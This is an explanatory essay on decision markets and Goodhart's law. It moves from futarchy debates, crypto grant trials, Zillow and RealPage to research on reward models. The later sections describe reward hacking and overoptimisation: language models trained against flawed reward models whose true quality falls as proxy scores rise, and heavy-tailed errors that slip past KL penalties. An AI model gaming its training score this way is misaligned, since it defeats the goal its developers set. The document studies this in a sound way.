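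Bond and Goldstein recommend that in the corrective case governments still use prices, but less than fully, and collect information of their own. This gives a council a second reason to keep paying for inspectors and surveys, besides what it learns from them directly. Conditional markets also avoid part of the problem. Trades in the bypass market count only if the council builds the road, so traders don't have to guess whether it will, though they may still wonder why it chose to.

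### Correlation and effect

Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) uses betting prices to estimate that Platner, a Democratic candidate, was reducing his party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. This assumes that the news behind the price changes affected only the chance that he would drop out. If the same news had also hurt the party, the estimate would be wrong. Hanson's conditional contracts would let people trade directly on the party's chance of winning if he stayed and if he dropped out, but that alone would not separate the effect of a decision from the effects of whatever caused it.

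In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight argued that this problem is enough to make futarchy fail. In one example, the chair of Tesla's board is considering whether to fire Elon Musk. If traders think she would fire him only out of hatred, they will expect her to harm Tesla in other ways too. The share price conditional on firing him will then be low even if his replacement would do a better job. A town could have the same problem if its council approved liquor stores only when the town was desperate for money. Traders would then predict low property values conditional on approval because the town was in trouble.

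Letting the market make the decision does not fully solve this. Dynomight imagines two coins, each with its own market. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and the other market is cancelled. Coin A has a 60 per cent chance of heads. Coin B has either two heads or two tails, with a 59 per cent chance of two heads. A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B if other people may find out which kind it is before the market closes. If B has two heads, those people will bid up its price, B will be flipped, and the trader will collect $1. If it has two tails, they will sell, A will be flipped instead, and the trader will get a refund.

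So8res, a commenter on the post, replied that this reasoning fails for the person whose bid would move B into first place. That person can't count on someone else having discovered the truth, so they should bid only if they believe B is really better. Dynomight agreed that the last bidder has a reason to be honest but was not reassured, because everyone would then want to wait until the last second.

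Bolton Bailey tested the example on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, with a rule that everyone would learn the truth about B a day before the market closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B's price rose to about 90 per cent. By the close, traders knew the truth about B, and prices were correct. Dynomight then described a variant in which traders might not learn the truth before the market ends. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market ends at once and an equal chance that everyone learns the truth about B.

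Let U be a fair price for B before either event, assuming that it stays above A's. If the market ends first, B is worth 59 cents. If the news comes first, the contract pays $1 when B has two heads, and the buyer gets U back when it has two tails. So

U = ½(0.59) + ½(0.59 + 0.41U)

which gives a U of about 74 cents. If the chance of two heads were only 45 per cent, the same calculation would give about 62 cents, still more than A's 60. The market could then choose a coin that is 15 percentage points worse.

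In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both of Dynomight's cases. He says the bias appears only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and the decision depends on that information. His remedy is to announce exactly when the decision will be made, base it directly on the prices at that time, and let people with inside knowledge trade beforehand. If a city isn't sure when to decide, it can hold a new market at each possible date and include "wait" as an option.

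Another fix, which Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* (Overcoming Bias), is to randomly reject about 5 per cent of the changes that the market would have approved. Rejection would then be weaker evidence that a proposal has hidden faults, so prices conditional on rejection would be more reliable. Prices conditional on approval could still be biased.

Randomness also helps with traders who profit from a bad decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites work by Othman and Sandholm showing that, in some decision markets, a trader who knows everything and has no stake in the policy can gain by getting a worse option chosen. Suppose plan A would raise property values by $10 million, as its price implies. Plan B would raise them by $8 million, but its price implies only $4 million. Each contract pays $1 for every $1 million that property values rise. A trader who pushes B's price up to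 $8 earns nothing, because the city chooses A and cancels the trades in B. If she instead buys seven contracts, at prices rising in $1 steps from $4 to $10, the next price is $11 and the city chooses B. She has paid $49 for contracts that pay $56. If the city sometimes chose B at random, regardless of the prices, she could also earn money by pricing B correctly.

This exchange suggests that calling the flaw "fundamental" overstates it, but a conditional price estimates a policy's effect only if the rules ensure that it does. Hanson's zoning scheme meets this condition better than most, because each decision is made on a fixed day and depends on prices. It would meet it less well if council members could override the result after learning something that traders did not know.

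### Optimism's grants contest

In 2025 Optimism, which runs a network for crypto applications, tried a version of futarchy on its grants. The target was "total value locked", the dollar value of the deposits that people keep in an application. Optimism asked forecasters which projects would most increase these deposits across the Superchain, a group of linked networks, if each were given 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The five projects with the highest forecasts would get the grants.

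Forecasters used play tokens to buy "UP" if they thought a project would beat the current estimate and "DOWN" if they thought it would fall short, and the most successful would receive a reward in OP. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, after removing 4,122 suspected bots. Almost nine in ten forecasters were new to its governance. Optimism's Grants Council, which normally makes such decisions, chose its own five from the same 22 projects. Optimism then compared how deposits changed over 84 days, from 20 March to 12 June.

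Both groups chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm. Across each group's top five, the forecasters' projects gained about $32.5 million more in deposits than the council's. Most of this gap came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The forecasters chose the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst of all those either group chose. Because the result depends on one project and one point, it is weak evidence of which method would win if Optimism repeated the contest.

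The council was also an awkward comparison. In a reply to *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, one of its members said the council had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, whereas it normally examines detailed plans. The member thought a random choice of projects would have been a better control. Optimism answered that it had left the council free to run its usual application process.

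The forecasts were much too high. The five winning projects had a combined forecast of about $239 million in new deposits, but according to the reply from the council's side, the actual gain was about $31 million. Optimism describes the error as roughly $200 million. It suggests that forecasters exaggerated because they had nothing to lose with play money, and that some may have tried to steer grants to particular projects. Every project started with a forecast of $50 million, and even the tenth-placed project's was still $37.4 million at the end.

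Participants noticed some of these problems during the contest. In the discussion under *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions*, one group pointed out that a team could easily organise votes for its own project. Another participant, who had started with just 100 play tokens, found that selling them would have changed the top five. These individual accounts show that manipulating the result would have been easy, but not how often anyone did it.

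Rocket Pool had the highest forecast, at $59 million, but recorded zero. The company issues a token called rETH and had planned to encourage people to deposit it on the Superchain. But the measure counted only deposits in Rocket Pool's own application, not rETH deposited in other applications, so the project could have done what it promised and still scored nothing. The council missed this too, and ranked Rocket Pool second. Better forecasters might have read the definition more carefully, but the measure would still have counted the wrong deposits.

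To test whether the grants had caused the growth, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later compared projects just above and below the grant cutoff, which had almost identical forecasts. Projects with grants seemed to grow more, but once the analysis adjusted for each project's growth before the contest, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The analysis could easily have missed a real effect, because its 8,514 daily observations came from only 22 projects, five of which had grants.

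The contest's question made this outcome more likely because it was about how much a project would grow with a grant, not how much of that growth the grant would cause. A project that would gain $40 million anyway would beat one that would gain $20 million with a grant and nothing without it, although the money would do more good in the second. A council that paid for improvements wherever it expected prices to rise most would make the same mistake.

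### Trials with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports another crypto project, corrected that mistake in a smaller trial. The foundation's *Futarchy Meets Governance* explains that forecasters deposited USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, instead of play money. Geer (2025) reports that 29 of them traded more than $70,000 over five days in July 2025. For each of four lending projects, one market predicted its deposits with a $100,000 grant and another predicted them without it. The grant went to Morpho, the project with the biggest difference between the two predictions.

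A month later, Morpho's average deposits were $207 million, 11.8 per cent above the forecast. This is much closer than Optimism's forecasters came, but it is a single result, and the use of real money was not the only difference between the two trials. The result also tests only the forecast for deposits with the grant. Morpho won the money because of the predicted difference between its deposits with and without the grant. Nobody can check that prediction, because the foundation cancelled the trades on what Morpho would have done without the grant. Geer calls the pilot a success but warns about its complexity and about bias from insiders. The foundation had scheduled a second market for that August, according to Uniswap Foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*.

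Some crypto organisations have gone beyond trials. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that MetaDAO, a company-like group that offers futarchy to other projects, has signed up at least a dozen teams.

None of these organisations has tested property value as a target. Crypto deposits appear in public records every day, and their owners can move them within minutes, so 84 days may be long enough to see some response. A new school may take years to affect house prices, and most homes will not sell in that time. Traders would also have to tie up their money for longer. At 4 per cent a year, $1,000 in savings grows to about $1,480 in ten years, so traders would earn more by saving than by correcting small errors in a ten-year forecast.

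The crypto trials also had no Harberger tax, no neighbours whose homes could lose value and no tenants whose rent could rise. Forecasters in both trials estimated deposits, which the organisers wanted to increase. A council would still have to judge whether higher property values had made its residents better off, and it could not do that by checking how accurately traders had predicted those values.

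## How selection separates a score from its goal

Optimism's forecasters greatly overestimated the deposits that the five winning projects would attract. Play money and self-interest probably explain much of the error. But some overestimation is likely even when forecasters are honest and careful, because picking the five highest of 22 forecasts favours those that are too high. A designer can estimate this effect in advance.

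### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional, and it is one of their four mechanisms. Each can affect a council that uses property value as a target:

- Regressional: the score is the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a large error. The plan with the highest forecast rise in property value will usually disappoint.
- Extremal: the score and the goal move together over the ordinary range but not far outside it. Higher prices may go with better services in most towns, but a town with prices ten times the average may be a resort full of empty second homes.
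- Causal: the score and the goal are related only because something else affects both. Rich people tend to be healthier and to live in expensive houses, but making houses more expensive by refusing permits would not improve anyone's health.
- Adversarial: other people learn what the score is and use it for their own ends. The owner who declares an extra $1 million for a week to get a liquor store approved is doing this.

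Records of past forecasts can help a council estimate the regressional effect. They are much less useful for the adversarial one, because people had no reason to manipulate the forecasts before money depended on them.

### The best of 100 plans

Suppose a council compares 100 plans. Each has a true value to residents, V, and a score, S = V + E, where E is the forecaster's error. V and E are independent and normally distributed (they follow the usual bell curve), and both average zero. If their variances are σ²_V and σ²_E, the expected true value of a plan with score S is

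S × σ²_V / (σ²_V + σ²_E)

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true value. If the two variances are equal, V and E have the same distribution, so the sum alone gives no reason to think that one contributed more than the other, and each accounts for half of the score on average. If E is three times as spread out as V, its variance is nine times as large, and it can be treated as the sum of nine independent parts, each distributed like V. The score then has ten interchangeable parts, and V accounts for a tenth of it on average.

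The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the true value, V, has a standard deviation of $1 million. If the forecasting error has the same standard deviation, scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, million dollars, so the winning plan scores about $3.5 million and is worth about $1.8 million. If the error's standard deviation is three times as large, that of the scores rises to √10, or about 3.16, million dollars. The winner then scores about $7.9 million but is worth about $0.8 million, so the less accurate forecaster produces a winner with a higher score and a lower true value.

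Selection still helps in both cases, since a plan chosen at random would be worth nothing on average. But taking the score literally is dangerous. If the plan that scores $3.5 million costs $2.5 million, it appears to make a $1 million profit but can be expected to lose about $0.7 million.

A council can correct for this by multiplying each score by the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true value. This can change the ranking only if some forecasts are less reliable than others. A score of $5 million from the more reliable forecaster implies a true value of $2.5 million, which is more than the $0.8 million implied by a score of $7.9 million from the less reliable one.

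To estimate the share, the council can compare past scores with later measurements of how much residents gained, and square the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.71 gives a share of about a half, and one of 0.32 gives about a tenth. If later measurements don't exist, the council can ask two forecasters to score the same plans separately. When their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their scores equals the share. But if both forecasters ignore tenants, their errors will be similar and the correlation will overstate the share.

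Multiplying the correlation by 2.51 also gives the winner's true value, in standard deviations of true value. In the study of American school bonds, the correlation between a project type's effect on house prices and its effect on test scores was −0.07. If individual projects followed the same pattern, the project that raised house prices most out of 100 would be 0.18 standard deviations below average in its effect on test scores.

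### When the error depends on the goal

So far the error has had nothing to do with a plan's true value, but property value often breaks this assumption. A plan that keeps homes scarce scores too high partly because it shuts out people who would have lived in them. If V and E are jointly normal with covariance c, the fraction becomes

(σ²_V + c) / (σ²_V + σ²_E + 2c)

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives this fraction for very high scores, assuming that the goal varies more than the error. The fraction is then always positive, so the expected true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The paper calls this case "benign", although the score becomes almost useless for telling which of the very highest-scoring options is better.

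The fraction can turn negative when the error varies more than the goal. For example, if true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 9 and their covariance is −2, the fraction is −1/6. The best of 100 plans then scores about $6.1 million but has an expected true value of about −$1.0 million, so the council would do better to choose a plan at random. This can happen without any extremely large error, as long as the things that inflate the score also tend to harm residents.

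### Rare but very large errors

Normally distributed errors do relatively little damage because huge ones almost never occur. Real forecasts can also contain other mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or a boundary that leaves out the people who lose. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 contains a mistake so large that the plan outscores every plan without one. Suppose too that these mistakes vary so much in size that the plan with the largest always wins, whatever its merits. The other plans have normally distributed errors with the same variance as true value.

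| Plans compared | True value of winner with ordinary errors only | Chance that at least one plan has a huge mistake | True value of winner with huge mistakes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.1m | 1% | $1.1m |
| 100 | $1.8m | 10% | $1.6m |
| 1,000 | $2.3m | 63% | $0.8m |
| 10,000 | $2.7m | nearly 100% | about $0 |

Comparing more plans always helps when the errors are ordinary, but when they include huge mistakes, it helps only up to somewhere between 100 and 200 plans. Beyond that it does harm, because the council increasingly selects plans that score well by mistake.

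El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove similar results for several shapes of error. In two of their cases, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises with harder selection and then levels off. If it follows a power law, in which very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, the expected goal rises, then falls sharply and ends where it would have been with no selection. This is because an extreme score then almost certainly comes from an extreme error, which is as likely for a bad option as for a good one.

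The goal can have extreme values too. When both the goal and the error follow power laws, the reliability of a very high score depends on which of them produces extreme values more often. If a few plans would transform the town, as a new railway station might, and forecasting errors are modest by comparison, a very high score is an excellent guide to the goal.

For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection may become counterproductive once the selected fraction is smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, this means choosing at least about the top half of the options. Choosing the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures do not apply generally. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins only when selection is thousands of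 times stricter than this rule implies.

They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the system shows. The score underestimated how strongly the system would affect the user. Across 100,000 versions of the system, score and goal correlated at 0.8, but the version with the highest score achieved 986 on the goal, while the best version achieved 56,539. A strong correlation across all the options is therefore weak evidence of how well the few highest-scoring ones meet the goal.

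In the cases with independent errors, hard selection wastes effort but does no worse on average than a random choice. The expected goal can fall without limit only if the error is related to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every option, but extreme errors are more common among worse options, so the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets harder. Something similar might happen in a town if its most destructive proposals, such as clearing a whole district, were also the most prone to extreme forecasting errors.

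Errors with thinner tails can do more damage than errors with thicker ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors occur mainly when the goal is low, so raising the required score drives the expected goal towards its minimum. The expected goal falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. Doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to about a quarter with one thickness of tail, and to about a sixteenth with a thinner one. A designer therefore needs to know which options have large errors, as well as how often large errors occur.

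### Leaving something out of the score

A score can diverge from its goal even without random error, because it can measure everything it covers accurately and still omit something people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which several desirable attributes compete for limited resources and the optimiser's score depends on only some of them.

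The paper's example is a website that recommends content, but the same arithmetic works for a town. Suppose residents care equally about sports grounds, classrooms, ventilation and drainage, while house prices depend only on the first two. Welfare is the sum of the levels of all four. Providing each one costs the square of its level, and the total budget is 100.

| Sports grounds and classrooms, each | Ventilation and drainage, each | Score | Welfare |
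|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, welfare rises with the score because the town has neglected its sports grounds and classrooms. After the second row, each gain in the score comes with a larger loss in ventilation and drainage. The last step raises the score by only 0.14 and lowers welfare by 1.86.

The general theorem states that, for any level of welfare, however low, fully optimising an incomplete score eventually pushes welfare to that level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that people always want more of every attribute, that more of each uses up a shared limited resource, and that the score stays fixed while the optimiser raises it as far as possible. It also requires that any outcome in which an attribute is extreme be either impossible or very bad.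 This condition is likely to hold when each extra unit of an attribute matters less than the last.

A council rarely meets all of these assumptions. In the table, ventilation can't fall below zero, so the damage stops at 14.14. Building regulations may set a higher minimum. The council may also stop well short of full optimisation, and a better drain may prevent repairs and so free money for a classroom. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that welfare can rise if the optimiser leaves the omitted attributes unchanged or, under further assumptions, if people revise the score often enough.

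### When a penalty for unusual behaviour fails

A designer who distrusts a score may try to keep the optimiser close to its normal behaviour. Engineers often do this when they train a language model on a reward model, which predicts human ratings. From the predicted rating they subtract a penalty called the KL divergence, which measures how far the new system's outputs depart from the old system's. It is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new system is than the old one to produce each output.

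*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows. Some systems can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty, yet be no more useful than the original.

For example, suppose the original system has a 1 in t³ chance of earning a reward of at least t. A new system behaves the same way except that its chance of earning such a reward is 10 in t. Rewards of at least t average 1.5t, so this adds about 15 to its average reward. If t is 1,000, the new system earns such a reward once in 100 tries instead of once in a billion, and the penalty is about 0.15. If t is 1 million, the gain is still about 15 but the penalty is only about 0.0003, because the new system departs from the original's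 behaviour less often. If the original chance instead fell exponentially, as e^−t, the gain and the penalty would both be about 10 for either value of t, so they would cancel out.

Similarly, a rule that lets a town manager change only one decision in a thousand offers little protection if a single reassessment can add $1 billion to the property total.

This result shows that nearly unpenalised high scorers are possible, but Kwa and colleagues point out that they are only one family of high scorers, so training may not usually find them. They also prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, relaxing the penalty can increase true usefulness without limit. The reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, but they doubt that the error is independent of true usefulness in practice, which limits where the theorem applies.

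### Very capable optimisers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer would have to specify to make a score safe for an almost perfectly competent optimiser. The score depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the optimiser learns about the world. The optimiser then finds the course of action with the highest expected score.

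Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and do little damage. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world to suit it. They assume that the second outcome is much worse and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two, so catastrophe in their model comes from competence.

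Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences that a safe score must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the greatest chance that a capable optimiser could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the worlds it might face. D is larger when the safety threshold is further above what an arbitrary objective would achieve. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the score has to identify a long list of good outcomes rather than just one.

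The minimum depends heavily on these two quantities. On a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the score needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, a small file. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome in full could take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. That would be prohibitive, but it is an empirical estimate and not part of the proof.

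The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that residents like a one-hectare park would not help predict whether they like one of 1.1 hectares. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, but the groups must still be independent of each other. Human preferences are more structured than this, since someone who learns that people dislike flooding in one district can reasonably infer that they dislike it in the next.

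Limited capability changes the result. Marklund and colleagues also consider an optimiser that is penalised for departing from a harmless starting policy, and they treat a weaker penalty as greater optimisation pressure. They prove that some combination of score and pressure does better than the starting policy, however little information the designer can supply. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. The proof requires only a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that policies which look equally good at the start differ in true value.

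This is because even a weak hint about which of two parks residents prefer can help a council choose better than it would at random, provided it doesn't then use the hint to redesign the town. But the theorem shows only that a useful score exists, not that property value is one or how far a council can safely optimise it.

The paper's model also does not cover a designer who keeps correcting the score, or an AI system that engineers train for a limited time and then deploy without further training. Such a system might still act as though it were maximising a score, but the theorem does not show that it would.

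### Applying the theorems to real choices

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from the work on tails. They argue that because nobody can write down human goals exactly, nobody can know the distribution of a score's errors or find the breaking point in advance. They consider harmful divergence a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation and call for a limit on how far developers optimise it.

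Maier and colleagues' claim that avoiding such harm requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal goes beyond the theorems. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's exponential case, the error has no upper limit while the goal does, yet harder selection makes the goal level off instead of falling. Maier and colleagues also argue that errors can grow in any of the many directions a score leaves unconstrained. This is plausible for a system that can act in countless ways, but less so for a council choosing among a dozen plans. If one plan in 1,000 contains a huge mistake, the chance that at least one of the dozen does is about 1.2 per cent.

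The number of plans the council receives can understate how much selection has taken place. If developers tried thousands of versions and submitted those with the best forecasts, most of the selection happened before the council saw any plans. The council would have to ask the developers how many versions they tried.

Maier and colleagues make a stronger case that the breaking point is hard to find. Suppose the council checks 50 past projects and finds no huge mistakes. If one project in 1,000 contains such a mistake, a sample of 50 has a 95 per cent chance of including none. The council would need about 3,000 projects for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Few towns have records of that many, so a council can't rely on past errors alone. It also has to work out how a forecast could go badly wrong, for example by counting the homes behind a levee and leaving out those across the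 river.

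## AI systems trained on a measured objective

A company that makes thousands of price forecasts a year should discover its mistakes sooner than a council that makes a dozen, but it can lose money on them faster. Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, lost money this way in 2021. Through its Zillow Offers programme, the company forecast what a house would sell for, bought it from the owner, then repaired and resold it.

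### Zillow's offers to homeowners

Zillow Group (2021) announced in November that it would close its house-buying programme. In the third quarter, it had reduced the book value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. The division that included the programme lost $422 million before tax that quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it was still going to buy. It planned to cut about 25% of its staff. Fortune (2021) reported that Zillow still held 9,800 houses.

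Forecasting errors that average zero can still cause losses like these. Suppose a company makes 300 offers, each equal to its estimate of what the house is worth. A hundred are $20,000 too low, 100 are exactly right and 100 are $20,000 too high. Owners know about the damp in the cellar and the noise next door, so they accept 10 of the low offers, 30 of the accurate ones and 60 of the high ones. The company buys 100 houses and overpays by $10,000 on average. Here the sellers select the errors and profit from them, whereas a council that picks the plan with the highest forecast selects the errors itself.

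It is unclear how much this selection contributed to Zillow's losses. Zillow Group did not mention it, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. In a letter to shareholders, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* (2021), the company admitted that its forecasts had been wrong in both directions. The return on each house had swung by about 12 percentage points, to an expected loss of 5 to 7 per cent. Sellers who accept only generous offers would cause a fairly steady loss, so a change in the market probably explains most of the swing. Selection could still have made the swing larger, since an offer based on last month's prices becomes more tempting when the market slows.

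### RealPage's recommended rents

Zillow's forecasting errors harmed the company itself. Rent-setting software sold by RealPage, a Texas company, may instead have benefited the landlords who used it at the expense of their tenants.

The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software used private information from competing landlords to set rents, and that some of its features limited rent cuts and aligned competitors' prices. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that the software helped set the rent for nearly one in four homes in multifamily buildings.

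Landlords can gain from setting rents together even if every estimate in the software is accurate. Suppose two similar buildings compete for tenants, and the landlords' costs do not depend on how many flats they let:

| Rents | Flats let in building A | Monthly income of A |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,000 | 35 | $35,000 |
| A charges $1,200, B charges $1,000 | 28 | $33,600 |
| Both charge $1,200 | 30 | $36,000 |
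| A charges $1,000, B charges $1,200 | 37 | $37,000 |

Neither landlord would raise the rent alone, and if both had raised it, either could earn more by cutting it. Software that maximised their combined income would keep both rents at $1,200. Each landlord would earn $1,000 more a month, while 60 households would each pay $200 more and ten flats would stand empty.

Software can also change rents without coordination, by helping landlords notice sooner that demand has changed. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate this effect from coordination using rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Buildings whose managers adopted such software charged less in downturns and more in recoveries, as better information would predict. But when Calder-Wang and Kim compared models of landlord behaviour, one in which users of the same software maximised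 their joint profit fitted the data better. They estimate that this added $25 a month to the average rent on 4.2 million homes, or about $1.3 billion a year.

That estimate depends on the models they compared. In the preliminary paper *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that pooling information can change rents even when each landlord sets them independently. A rise in rents after landlords adopt the software therefore does not by itself prove collusion.

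The courts did not settle the question either. A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the government in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case was still active, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

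Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Their lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced settlements of $359,925,000 for people who had rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants who settled denied wrongdoing. The court gave final approval in October 2026 (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*).

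A designer needs to know which of these problems a system has, because the remedies differ. Zillow needed better forecasts, or a way to buy fewer houses when its forecasts were uncertain. A more accurate estimate of landlords' joint income would only have helped RealPage's software raise rents further. The government's settlement instead bars the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and requires any private data used to train it to be at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts. The settlement still allows landlords to try to earn as much as they can.

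### How a score trains a system

Zillow and RealPage used software to produce numbers that companies then acted on. When engineers train a chatbot or a coding system, they use a number to adjust the system itself. That number may come from a business metric such as revenue per user, an automatic test of whether a program works, or a reward model.

To build a reward model, engineers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a model to give each answer a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts people's choice. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j is

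1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two numbers. A difference of 1 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88 per cent.

The engineers then use the score to train a language model. In one common method, the language model writes eight answers to a question and the training procedure compares each score with the group's average. Suppose seven answers score 1 and the eighth scores 9. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.6, so the eighth answer is about 2.6 standard deviations above average. The procedure adjusts the model strongly towards answers like that one and slightly away from the others. It makes the same adjustment whether the eighth answer is excellent or scored highly only because of an error in the reward model.

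Maier and colleagues argue that training would not produce a perfect maximiser even if the score were perfect. The model may be too limited to represent the best behaviour, its training examples may differ from the cases it handles later, and engineers stop before finding the best settings. A system in use can also change the conditions it learned from. Rent software might do this, because the rents it recommends become part of the market data used for its next recommendations.

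Maier and colleagues are right that a trained system almost never fully meets its stated objective, but this is not always bad. When the score is flawed, stopping early can protect the goal, as a 2022 OpenAI experiment showed.

### The curve that rises and falls

To find out when a reward model stops being useful, researchers have to compare its scores with what people prefer. Asking people to rate enough answers would have been very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and they treated its ratings as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model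 and checked the results with the gold one.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model as described above. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

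R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. For reinforcement learning, d inside the brackets becomes log d.

The next table illustrates the curve with invented coefficients. Both reward models have an α of 1, but the better one has half the β.

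| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With the worse reward model, choosing from more than about 147 answers lowers the gold score, while with the better one the score is still rising at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

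In their experiments, β fell smoothly as reward models got larger. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Independent, normally distributed errors would not have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues think the reward model mostly failed on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the model might also give a high score to an absurdly long one.

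The design leaves out the errors people may make when they choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The gold model's ratings were correct by definition, so they could not contain such errors. A curve measured against real people's interests could peak earlier.

### What later experiments added

Engineers can skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human-written ones. The formula from Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments fitted these results too, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Overoptimisation therefore persisted without a reward model, since a limited set of comparisons is itself a proxy with gaps that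 training can exploit.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they chose the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score.

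That peak rose roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55. If the rule still held, another improvement of the same size would require about 1.2 billion comparisons.

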